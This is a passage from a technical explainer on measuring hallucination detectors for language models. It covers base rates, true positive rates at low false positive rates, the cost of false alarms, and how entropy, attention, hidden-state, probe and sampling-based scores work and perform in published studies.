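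If the system withholds flagged answers without anyone checking them, users lose some correct answers. The same detector would withhold 95 factual answers and 15 hallucinated ones. Of the 1,890 answers that still reached users, 85 would be hallucinated, so the hallucination rate would fall from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. With a TPR of 75 percent, it would fall to 1.4 percent, and the system would withhold the same 95 factual answers.

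People who see mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal from a system that detects hackers is too costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

The harm from a miss depends on what the user does with the answer. A wrong date in a trivia answer may do none, but an invented package name can be dangerous because an attacker can register the name and wait for developers to install whatever is there. Churilov found at least 23 names among the models' suggestions that had previously hosted malware.

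If M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per answer is

π·(1 − TPR)·M + (1 − π)·FPR·F

The best operating point is the one that makes this smallest. (Someone may have to check the true flags as well. In that case M is the harm that a catch prevents, minus the cost of the check.) It is often easier to apply the rule one step at a time. Lowering the threshold pays off as long as

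(increase in TPR) / (increase in FPR) > (1 − π)·F / (π·M)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. Here is an invented detector with three operating points, again for 2,000 answers of which 100 are hallucinated:

| Operating point | False alarms | Misses | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | |
| FPR 1 percent, TPR 30 percent | 19 | 70 | 0.6 |
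| FPR 5 percent, TPR 50 percent | 95 | 50 | 3.8 |
| FPR 20 percent, TPR 80 percent | 380 | 20 | 9.5 |
| Flag everything | 1,900 | 0 | 76 |

A 5 percent false positive rate is best only if a miss is between 3.8 and 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the operator should choose 1 percent, and above it 20 percent. If a miss is more than 76 times as bad, the operator should check every answer and not use the detector. At a base rate of 30 percent these limits fall by a factor of about eight, so 20 percent is better than 5 percent once a miss is 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

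The rule treats F as a constant, which is a weakness. If users start to ignore warnings, each additional false alarm also leads them to ignore more true warnings, and the harm it does grows with the number of earlier false alarms.

### When a high false positive rate is right

By this rule, a high FPR makes sense when missing a hallucination is serious and checking a flagged output takes little effort. Lin and colleagues defend their fine-tuned detector on these grounds. They describe it as a first screening stage that narrows 1,161 reviews to 272 and keeps all 20 hallucinations, after which a person or a stronger model can make the final decision.

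The fine-tuned detector catches three more hallucinations than Claude Opus 4.7 but produces 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra catch. If checking a flagged review takes ten minutes, each extra catch takes almost 14 hours of checking. That is too much for a minor slip in a review, but it could be reasonable for an error in a medical guideline. Using a stronger model as a second stage to check the flagged reviews would save most of this time, but that model would have to be better than Claude Opus 4.7. If Claude Opus 4.7 did the final check and gave the same verdicts as before, it would reject the three hallucinations it had missed, and the first stage would add no catches.

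A program can check each package name a model suggests against the public registry in a moment, so there is little reason to check only the suspicious ones. However, the check shows only whether a package exists, so it doesn't help once an attacker has registered a name the model invented.

### Where the argument comes from

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the problem of base rates to software that monitors a computer network for attacks. It starts with the example of a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook this and assume that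 a positive result from an accurate test is probably correct.

Axelsson then imagines a small installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, its FPR must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. If it catches only 70 percent of those records, 58 percent of the alarms are still real. The TPR therefore matters much less than the FPR, which he calls the limiting factor for such systems. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and he expects the security officer to learn to ignore all alarms.

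Axelsson acknowledges that these numbers were assumptions, and hallucinations are far more common than the intrusions in his example. At a base rate of 5 percent, a detector that caught every hallucination would need an FPR of about 2.6 percent for two thirds of its flags to be correct. A detector with a TPR of 15 percent would need an FPR of about 0.4 percent for the same precision.

Reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR owes much to research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Such an attack can reveal, for instance, that someone was in a medical dataset. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers were judging these attacks by accuracy, which averages over all cases, or AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. They compare two hypothetical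 attacks. One identifies 0.1 percent of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05 percent of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone's privacy.

Their tests showed that the problem occurs in practice. A simple attack based on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts an example, was 60 percent accurate on an image classifier. But among the 1 percent of examples that the attack rated most likely to be members of the training data, it was right only 48 percent of the time. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20 percent. All its success came from recognizing examples that were not in the training data.

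Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1 percent or lower, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the low-FPR region. They noted that low FPRs were already a typical goal in computer security, and cited work on spam, malware and network intrusion. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) referred to a "growing consensus" that average accuracy is not a meaningful measure for membership inference attacks.

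Not all of this reasoning applies to hallucinations. An attacker who wants to extract training data succeeds with a few certain hits, and misses do no harm. A hallucination detector that catches 1 percent of hallucinations with certainty still leaves users exposed to the other 99 percent. Axelsson's argument applies more directly, because someone has to deal with the flags in both intrusion detection and hallucination detection.

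### Why 5 percent, and whether it is low enough

Sriramanan and colleagues list TPR at 5 percent FPR among the "standard" detection metrics but don't explain the choice of 5 percent in their main text. It may come from the customary significance level in statistics, which is also 5 percent. Li and colleagues used 10 percent instead.

Setting the limit below 5 percent has practical drawbacks. To allow one false positive, a test needs at least 20 factual answers at 5 percent, 100 at 1 percent and 1,000 at 0.1 percent. FAVA-Annotation has only 167. Many detectors also catch so few hallucinations at 5 percent that a stricter limit would leave little to compare.

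These reasons are matters of convenience and don't make 5 percent low enough for use. Carlini and colleagues consider FPRs between 3 and 40 percent too high to be practically meaningful for membership inference. For hallucination detection, the acceptable FPR depends on the base rate π, the share of answers that are hallucinated. If at least half of the flags should be correct, the FPR can be at most TPR × π/(1 − π). With a TPR of 15 percent, the highest acceptable FPR is 0.15 percent at a base rate of 1 percent, 0.8 percent at a base rate of 5 percent, and 6.4 percent at a base rate of 30 percent. At that TPR, an FPR of 5 percent is low enough for very hard questions, where hallucinations are common, but too high for routine ones.

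An answer can contain many claims, so it also matters whether the FPR applies to whole answers or to single claims. The ten answers that the postgraduates checked for Fan and colleagues contained about 12 claims each. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of factual claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 46 percent of entirely factual answers of that length. This falls to 11 percent of answers if it wrongly flags 1 percent of claims, and to about 1 percent of answers if it wrongly flags 0.1 percent.

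### Other measures

Partial AUROC is the area under the low end of the ROC curve, for example from 0 to 5 percent FPR. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average TPR over the range. If a detector catches 10 percent of hallucinations at FPRs up to 2 percent, and 30 percent at FPRs from 2 to 5 percent, its TPR at 5 percent FPR is 30 percent, but its average TPR over the range is 22 percent. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports partial AUROC alongside TPR at low FPR on the grounds that a summary over a range is more stable than a single point.

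FPR at 95 percent TPR measures a detector's false alarm rate when it must catch 95 percent of hallucinations, which suits cases where missing one is serious. Choosing this metric over TPR at 5 percent FPR can reverse a ranking. If each detector in the peer review test could only flag everything, flag nothing or use its operating point in the table, Claude Opus 4.7 would have a TPR of 85 percent at 5 percent FPR, and all the others would have zero. At 95 percent TPR, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B would have the lowest FPR, 22.1 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 would have to flag every review.

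A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. It shows what fraction of flags are correct, but it changes with the base rate, which is why Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR. The area under the curve can be misleading when the base rate is high. Sriramanan and colleagues report an area of 72.84 percent for SelfCheckGPT with Llama-2 on the sentences that Manakul and colleagues collected. The base rate there is 73 percent, and a detector that assigns scores at random has an expected area of about the base rate, so this result is no better than chance. The TPR of 4.81 percent at 5 percent FPR makes that much easier to see, because random scores would give a TPR of about 5 percent.

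## How detectors score an answer

A detector's score can come from the probabilities of the output tokens, the model's internal activity, or how the model responds when asked again. Except for a few closely related methods, the detectors below all appear in experiments by Wang and colleagues or Sriramanan and colleagues. All logarithms are natural.

### Token probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model where Ada Lowell (an invented person) was born, and it answers "She was born in Leeds." The answer has six tokens, including the full stop. Suppose also that ten cities each have a probability of 0.10 at the position of "Leeds", and that every other position has only one alternative token, which gets the rest of the probability.

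| Token | Probability p | −log p | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| born | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Leeds | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

The average of −log p is 0.44, so the perplexity is 1.55. On average, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.55 equally likely tokens.

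Entropy uses the whole distribution at a position, including the tokens that the model didn't output:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here v runs over all tokens that could have come next. Logit entropy is the average of H over the answer, which is 0.57 in the example. (Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities.)

Window entropy is the highest average of H over any short run of consecutive tokens. With windows of two tokens, the highest average is (2.30 + 0.33)/2, or 1.31, from "Leeds" and the full stop.

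The window matters more in longer answers. If the model goes on for another 54 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 and one alternative, perplexity falls to 1.09 and logit entropy to 0.24, although the birthplace is as doubtful as before. Window entropy stays at 1.31. Its disadvantage is that a long answer is more likely to contain an uncertain stretch unrelated to any fact. Manakul and colleagues also tried the extreme case, a window of one token, scoring a sentence by its least likely token or its highest single entropy.

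Perplexity and entropy can disagree. If the model gave "London" a probability of 0.9 and "Leeds" 0.1, and sampling picked "Leeds", the −log p used to compute perplexity would be 2.30 because "Leeds" was unlikely, but the entropy would be only 0.33 because most of the probability was on "London".

Researchers often compute entropy from only part of the distribution. Sriramanan and colleagues use the 50 most likely tokens because they consider the rest mostly noise. Manakul and colleagues could use only five for GPT-3 because its API returned no more. Summing over five of the ten equally likely cities would give an entropy of 1.15 instead of 2.30.

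All these scores take almost no extra computation for someone who runs the model, because it computes the probabilities anyway. They are based on the idea that a model produces false tokens from flat distributions. But a distribution can also be flat because there are several ways to phrase the same thing. In the table, "She" has a higher entropy than "in", perhaps because the answer could have started with "Ada" and stated the same facts.

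### The attention score

In each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, attention heads use weights to combine information from each token and the tokens before it. For a text of m tokens, including the question, a head's weights form an m × m table called an attention map, in which row j holds the weights that token j gives to each token. Entries above the diagonal are zero because a token can't attend to later tokens. The other weights are positive, and each row adds up to 1.

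Here is an invented map for three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The attention score is the logarithm of this table's determinant, divided by m. Determinants are normally expensive to compute for large tables, but the zeros make this one easy. The first row has a single nonzero entry, so the determinant is that entry times the determinant of what remains after removing the first row and column. The remaining table has the same triangular shape, so the step repeats until only the product of the diagonal is left, 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. For each head, this gives

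attention score = (1/m) Σ log aⱼⱼ

where aⱼⱼ is the weight that token j gives to itself. In the example it is −0.94. If the last token gave itself a weight of 0.4, the score would rise to −0.71. The detector combines the scores of all heads in one layer, and treats a higher result as a sign of hallucination. In other words, it flags texts whose tokens attend more to themselves and less to what came before.

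Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a text about a television programme. The true version names the Discovery Channel as a partner, while the false one names the National Geographic Channel. Over the tokens of the channel's name and the preceding "The", the average log weight is −6.60 in the true version and −5.83 in the false one, or typical weights of about 0.14 and 0.29 percent. Where the false version replaces an Allosaurus with a Tyrannosaurus, some tokens after the error also have higher values. These observations come from a single pair of texts, and the explanation offered for them is loose. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that a model has learned enough true facts that it processes false ones differently.

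Dividing by m makes texts of different lengths only partly comparable, although they also count this comparability as an advantage. If every token spread its attention evenly, token j would give itself a weight of 1/j, and the score would be about −3.6 for 100 tokens and −5.9 for 1,000. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but more tokens still share it in a longer text. If hallucinated answers in a test set tend to be shorter than factual ones, the attention score could separate the two partly by length.

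Choosing the layer is also difficult. Sriramanan and colleagues picked it by its results on the test passages, so their published figures for this score are somewhat too high. They also suggest a fairer method, comparing layers on a few labelled pairs of texts. Even five pairs roughly reproduced the pattern across layers. Layers 19 to 23 of a 32-layer model were usually close to the best.

Combining the heads can also lose information. If hallucination raises the score in some heads and lowers it in others, the changes cancel out. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each head's score to a trained classifier as a separate input. The paper also proposes a different quantity for each token, the average attention it receives minus the attention it gives itself. These values again lie on the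 diagonal of a triangular table, so finding them takes as little computation as the original score.

### The hidden score

The hidden score, also from Sriramanan and colleagues, applies a determinant to the activations themselves. At a given layer, each token has an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The m vectors form the columns of a matrix H, and the score is the log determinant of HᵀH, divided by m:

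hidden score = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

The σᵢ are the singular values of H, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of m perpendicular directions. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape they span, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions.

Two vectors of length 1 at a right angle span a square of area 1, so the determinant is 1 and the score is 0. At an angle of 30 degrees, the area is 0.5, the determinant is 0.25, and the score is log(0.25)/2, or −0.69. If the vectors are parallel, the determinant is 0 and the score is minus infinity.

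A higher score again counts as a sign of hallucination. *D-Score* (2026) gives a geometric explanation for a related score that uses ratios of singular values. It suggests that an unsupported claim may conflict with what the model has learned, and that this conflict spreads the activations over more directions.

This matrix isn't triangular, so the detector has to compute its singular values, which takes longer than reading a diagonal. But the score's performance varies much less between layers. Sriramanan and colleagues recommend using a layer somewhat past the middle, such as layer 20 of 32.

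### The linear probe

The attention and hidden scores use a fixed formula. A linear probe instead learns from labelled examples which activations go with hallucinations. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is an activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the score is close to 1 for the hallucinated examples and close to 0 for the factual ones. The score depends on a single weighted sum, so the probe can use only differences between the two classes that lie along one direction in activation space.

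Wang and colleagues list four ways to reduce a text to one vector: the average over the input tokens, the last input token, the average over the output tokens, and the last output token. A probe on the input needs only the question, so it could raise a warning before the model writes anything.

The labels take the most effort to get. In a synthetic experiment they need no extra work, because the researchers know which people were in the training data. For natural questions, Binkowski and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as a hallucination, a non-hallucination or "rejected", which includes refusals. They also gave the rarer class more weight in training, so that the probe couldn't do well by always predicting the more common one. If GPT-4o-mini mislabels an answer, the probe learns from the wrong label.

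Performance on the training set, which Wang and colleagues used to choose the probe's layer, can be a poor guide. With thousands of weights and not many more examples, a probe can fit its training data almost perfectly at many layers, including layers where it would do badly on new answers. A separate validation set would avoid that. (Their appendix describes the probe results in the main plots as those of layer 21, shown as a representative example.)

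Once trained, the probe takes one multiplication per weight to score an answer. It can detect hallucinations even when the model is confident in them, as long as the activations differ consistently between hallucinations and other answers. Unlike the untrained scores, it relies on new hallucinations resembling those in its training data.

### Asking the model again

Other detectors measure how much the model's answers vary. Wang and colleagues ask the same question ten times and measure self-consistency as the share of answers that match the most frequent one. One minus that share can serve as the detection score. If six of the ten answers give Leeds as Ada Lowell's birthplace, the score is 0.4. Only ten scores are possible, so ties are common.

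The counting requires deciding which answers are the same, since "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" should count together. Wang and colleagues had a language model decide, and told it to ignore differences in phrasing but require numbers and dates to agree. Their prompt also included the correct answer, because the same step checked which group matched it. This could have influenced some of the groupings, and an operator wouldn't have the correct answer.

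Semantic entropy, the method of *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, uses the distribution of answers across all the groups. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarizes it, the method samples several answers, groups them by meaning with natural-language inference, and computes the entropy of the groups. Natural-language inference tests whether one text follows from another, and two answers belong in the same group if each follows from the other. Suppose ten answers split into groups of 6, 2 and 2 for one question and 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 for another. Self-consistency is 60 percent for both. If each group's probability is its share of the answers, semantic entropy is 0.95 for the first question and 1.23 for the second.

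*INSIDE* (2024) represents each sampled answer by one activation vector, without explicitly grouping the answers. Its score, EigenScore, is the log determinant of the covariance matrix of these vectors. As with the hidden score, but for whole answers instead of tokens, different meanings should produce vectors that point in different directions and span a larger volume. Identical answers would make the determinant zero, so the implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026) adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the matrix. *INSIDE* needs both repeated answers and access to activations.

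Self-consistency, semantic entropy and EigenScore all score the set of answers to a question, not each answer separately. If six of ten answers gave Leeds, the other four would score no higher than those six.

SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer instead. Manakul and colleagues first generate the main answer at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model prefer its likeliest tokens, and then sample 20 more at temperature 1, which gives more variety. They compare each sentence of the main answer with all 20 samples in one of five ways:

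- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answers them from the main answer and from each sample. The score depends on how often the two disagree.
- The n-gram variant counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in the samples and the main answer. In its simplest form, the rarest word in the sentence determines the score.
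- The NLI variant uses a natural-language inference model to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, and averages this over the samples.
- The prompt variant asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the score is the average.

The variants treat omissions differently. Suppose a sentence mentions a prize and most of the samples don't. The samples don't support the sentence, so the prompt variant should give it a high score even if the prize is real. The NLI model has a "neutral" category for such cases, but Manakul and colleagues leave it out and compute the probability from "contradiction" and "entailment". For a sample that fits neither, the score then depends on which of the two the model gives the higher probability.

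The prompt variant needs the most computation. The passages that Manakul and colleagues collected average eight sentences, so checking one means generating 20 more passages and then running about 160 prompts. They suggest the NLI variant as a practical compromise. They also found that weaker models, including LLaMA, couldn't do the yes/no comparison properly.

The behavioural method that needs the least computation is to prompt a model for a confidence rating. Wang and colleagues had models give a rating from 1 to 5 along with each answer. This requires only a few extra tokens and works through any API, but it allows just five scores. It also assumes that a model can assess its own answers and that its rating will reflect that assessment. The Self-Prompt detector is similar, but it prompts a model to assess whether a finished response is true.

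### When the original model is closed

Detectors that use only text work on closed models. To run other detectors on a closed model's answer, an operator can use an open model as a substitute. The substitute receives the question and the complete answer, with markers between them, rather than generating its own text, a technique called teacher forcing. In a single pass, it computes its activations, its attention maps, and the probability it would have given to each token of the answer. After "She was born in", for example, it might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.02, and the detector would use that number in place of the original model's 0.10.

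The substitute needs enough context. When Sriramanan and colleagues scored single sentences from GPT-3's biographies, they also supplied the person's name and all earlier sentences in the passage. A sentence that begins with "He" is hard to judge without that context.

However, a substitute's scores measure how probable the answer is under the substitute, which can be misleading about the original model. Manakul and colleagues point out that models have different styles, so a substitute may give a harmless phrase a low probability because it would have worded it differently. The substitute may also have learned fewer facts. If the original model learned where Ada Lowell was born and the substitute never did, a correct answer will look like a guess. But a substitute that has learned the true birthplace can help, because it may give a false one a low probability even if the original model gave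 it a high one.

Choosing a layer is also harder when a small model substitutes for a much larger one. Sriramanan and colleagues note that the layers of the two models do not correspond in any simple way.

Sampling methods need extra answers from the model under test, so using a substitute model requires more care. For FAVA-Annotation, Sriramanan and colleagues generated 20 new responses to each prompt with GPT-3 and used them for both SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE. Those responses show how much GPT-3 varies on a prompt, which is only indirect evidence about a passage that another model wrote.

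### Running times

Sriramanan and colleagues timed seven detectors on FAVA-Annotation, with Llama-2-7B on a single Nvidia A5000 graphics card. These are the average times per passage:

| Detector | Extra responses | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Prompt | none | 0.17 |
| Attention score, all 32 layers | none | 0.22 |
| Logit entropy | none | 0.23 |
| Hidden score, all 32 layers | none | 2.72 |
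| Llama-2 fine-tuned to mark errors | none | 9.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 20 | 75.87 |
| INSIDE | 20 | 97.64 |

The attention score is about 345 times as fast as SelfCheckGPT and 444 times as fast as INSIDE, mostly because those two methods need the model to generate 20 more passages. A model can read a finished passage in one pass, but it needs a separate pass for every token it writes. An operator who chose one layer for the hidden score could skip 31 of the 32 singular value computations, which would probably cut that score's time to about 0.3 seconds.

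These ratios apply to passages. An answer to a birthplace question has only a few tokens, so generating ten more answers takes little time. An operator can also generate the extra answers in parallel, which shortens the wait but requires more memory.

### The shared assumption

Most of these detectors assume that a model's uncertainty or internal activity reveals a hallucination. According to *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, entropy and likelihood scores assume that hallucinated content deviates statistically from the training data or the context. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* justifies comparing repeated samples by arguing that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer has no stable belief, so its answers to the same question are often incompatible.

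Sriramanan and colleagues observe that a model which hallucinates in one response often gives the true version in another. They infer that the model has learned the relevant facts and will react internally to a false statement. They acknowledge that this requires the training data to cover the topic reasonably well. Their argument for the internal scores therefore depends on the model having learned something that the false answer contradicts, whereas sampling works best when the model has not learned the answer and its responses vary. A model has no such knowledge of people who never appeared in its training data, like those in Wang and colleagues' synthetic tests.

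Both arguments also hold only if the model has learned nothing that strongly favors the wrong answer. If a model has learned that people called Lowell usually come from Leeds, it may give "Leeds" a high probability, repeat it in all ten samples and rate its confidence at 5, even if it has never read about Ada. A linear probe could still detect the error, but only if the activations for a guess from the surname differ from those for a fact learned in training.

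## What detectors achieve at 5 percent FPR

In the tests that Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024, no detector caught more than about a third of hallucinations at an FPR of 5 percent, and most caught fewer than one in six. Trained probes have probably done better since then. But few papers give the TPR at a low FPR, so readers often have to estimate it from the AUROC.

### Untrained scores in 2024

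Sriramanan and colleagues presented their work at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, with TPR at 5 percent FPR next to AUROC in most of their tables. The models that computed the scores were Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. All three are small and long superseded, so the results are a historical baseline. These are the main ones for the human-marked passages in FAVA-Annotation:

| Score | Model | AUROC | TPR at 5 percent FPR |
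| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention score | Llama-2 | 72.34 | 14.97 |
| Attention score | Vicuna | 71.69 | 24.55 |
| Attention score | Llama-3 | 68.19 | 15.57 |
| INSIDE | Llama-2 | 59.03 | 13.17 |
| Hidden score | Llama-2 | 58.44 | 11.98 |
| Window entropy | Llama-2 | 56.90 | 2.99 |
| Logit entropy | Llama-2 | 53.80 | 2.99 |
| Perplexity | Llama-2 | 53.22 | 3.59 |

Perplexity and the two entropies catch fewer hallucinations than random scores would, although with only 167 hallucinated passages the shortfall could be chance. (The paper gives exactly the same AUROC, accuracy and TPR for these three scores with Llama-3. Two models with different vocabularies would hardly agree on nine numbers to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

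The attention score has almost the same AUROC with Llama-2 and Vicuna, but it catches 25 passages with Llama-2 and 41 with Vicuna. Most of this difference seems to come from the choice of layer, which is 21 for Llama-2 and 19 for Vicuna. With Llama-2 at layer 19, the score catches 39 passages (23.35 percent), although its AUROC is slightly lower than at layer 21.

Training didn't help in these experiments. The classifier on layer 30 caught only one hallucinated passage, and another on layer 20 caught none. The split left only about 220 passages for training, very few for a classifier with thousands of inputs. A logistic regression that combined the scores did no better than the attention score alone.

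The ranking of the detectors changes almost completely on another part of FAVA, where a language model inserted errors into correct texts. Window entropy catches 34 percent of the altered texts with Llama-2 and 28 percent with Llama-3, and logit entropy catches 26 and 28 percent. The attention score catches 11.6 and 19.6 percent, and the hidden score catches 4 percent with Llama-2, which is about chance. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that inserting an error changes the probabilities of the whole sequence. The prompts in this test also included reference documents, which may have made the true wording easier to predict and the false wording harder.

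No method exceeds a TPR of 10 percent on the GPT-3 sentences that Manakul and colleagues collected. With Llama-3, the attention score reaches 9.48 percent and SelfCheckGPT reaches 5.10 percent. On the news summaries in RAGTruth, window entropy has the highest overall TPR at 10.08 percent. The attention score reaches 9.87 percent, a difference of one summary out of 466. The paper's list of limitations includes the low TPR at low FPRs.

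### Why AUROC and TPR can disagree

AUROC averages the TPR over all FPRs, and those up to 5 percent are only a twentieth of the range, so a detector can have a good AUROC and still catch few hallucinations at a low FPR. A detector with an AUROC of 0.72 could have a TPR anywhere from 0 to about 76 percent at 5 percent FPR.

An estimate therefore needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that scores for factual and hallucinated answers are normally distributed with the same spread, and hallucinated answers score higher on average. Let the factual scores have mean 0 and the hallucinated scores mean d, both with standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

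1. Five percent of the factual scores lie above 1.645, so that is the threshold.
2. The share of hallucinated scores above the threshold is Φ(d − 1.645).
3. The difference between a random hallucinated score and a random factual one has mean d and standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive is the AUROC, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2).
4. Solving for d and substituting it into step 2 gives

TPR = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

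This predicts a TPR of 21 percent for an AUROC of 0.72, 32 percent for 0.80, 57 percent for 0.90 and 75 percent for 0.95. Raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 nearly doubles the predicted number of hallucinations caught.

The next table compares the formula with some of Sriramanan and colleagues' results. "Marked" refers to FAVA-Annotation, "invented" to its passages about invented things, and "inserted" to the altered texts.

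| Errors | Score | AUROC | Predicted TPR | Measured TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked | Attention score, Vicuna | 71.69 | 20 | 24.55 |
| Marked | Attention score, Llama-2 | 72.34 | 21 | 14.97 |
| Marked | Window entropy, Llama-2 | 56.90 | 8 | 2.99 |
| Invented | Attention score | 75.22 | 25 | 31.67 |
| Invented | Hidden score | 80.53 | 33 | 16.67 |
| Inserted | Window entropy, Llama-2 | 77.00 | 27 | 34.00 |
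| Inserted | Perplexity, Llama-2 | 74.20 | 23 | 26.00 |
| Inserted | Perplexity, Llama-3 | 73.48 | 22 | 13.20 |

Many of these departures are small enough to be due to chance, especially for invented errors, where there were only 60 hallucinated passages. Chance is a less likely explanation for the two perplexity rows. Their AUROCs differ by less than a point on the same 500 texts, but perplexity under Llama-2 detects 65 of the 250 altered texts, while perplexity under Llama-3 detects 33.

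Real departures from the formula reflect the tails of the two score distributions. Suppose the AUROC is 0.72, but the hallucinated scores are one and a half times as spread out as the factual ones. Then some hallucinations have extreme scores, and the TPR rises from 21 to 35 percent. If the hallucinated scores are only half as spread out as the factual ones, most are a little above the factual average but hardly any are above the threshold, so the TPR falls to about 2 percent.

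A long upper tail among the factual answers also lowers the TPR, because a few factual answers with very high scores push the threshold up. Perplexity could easily have such a tail, since correct text full of rare names or unusual phrases also has high perplexity. On invented errors, the hidden score's AUROC of 80.53 suggests that most hallucinated passages score higher than most factual ones. But at 5 percent FPR, the hidden score detects only 10 of the 60 hallucinated passages, while the attention score detects 19 despite its lower AUROC.

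### What the attention and hidden scores respond to

A high score may also have little to do with whether a statement is false. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested both scores on short responses with numerical answers. The questions asked for the product of two numbers, the year of a historical event, or the number of times a word appears in a sequence. They altered correct responses in five ways and measured how well the scores of Llama-3.1-8B separated altered responses from correct ones. These are the AUROCs for the most severe alterations, with all three kinds of question mixed together:

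| Alteration | Hidden score | Attention score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Added hedge, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Cut off early | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both scores are much better at detecting an irrelevant or unfinished response than a false one. Responses that contradict themselves nearly always score lower than correct ones, so a detector would not flag them. The repetition in these responses may be the cause, since similar activation vectors lower the hidden score and longer texts tend to lower the attention score.

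The scores do better when the test contains only one kind of question. The hidden score has an AUROC of 0.92 for wrong products, and the attention score has one of 0.75 for wrong years. They do worse on a mixed test because the typical score differs more between kinds of question than between right and wrong answers to the same kind. With a single threshold, the kind of question with the highest scores can account for most of the permitted false positives, while errors on the other kinds stay below the threshold. By the formula, a drop in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.57 would reduce the TPR from 63 to 8 percent.

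Yeats and colleagues fix this by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They change the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, score each copy, and measure how many standard deviations the original's score lies from the copies' average. For the smallest errors, this raises the AUROC to 0.96 with the hidden score and 0.89 with the attention score, even when the questions are mixed. Ordinary text is harder to alter than a number, because the detector would first have to find the claim in question and then produce plausible alternatives to it.

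### Trained detectors and judges

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) provides the best recent evidence on trained probes at a low FPR. Its probes score each token of a long answer. Linear probes have AUROCs above 0.85, and LoRA probes, which also train a small set of extra weights inside the model, exceed 0.89. At 10 percent FPR, the LoRA probes detect up to about 70 percent of hallucinated entities, such as names and dates, while entropy detects about 30 percent.

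At 10 percent FPR, the constant in the formula is 1.282 instead of 1.645, and the formula predicts a TPR of 70 percent for an AUROC of 0.90. This agrees well with the measured TPR of the LoRA probes. If the formula also holds at 5 percent FPR, these probes would catch about 57 percent of hallucinations. For short trivia answers, where their AUROC is above 0.96, it predicts at least 80 percent.

The amount of training data may explain much of the difference between the probes and the 2024 classifiers. For three other models, the probes were trained on 2,000 annotated answers per model, and the LoRA probes had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90 on long answers.

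*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar AUROCs, from 0.874 to 0.900, for a detector with 8 billion parameters. The formula would give TPRs of 49 to 57 percent. But the test uses only tokens from incorrect responses, so it doesn't measure how often the detector flags something in an entirely correct response.

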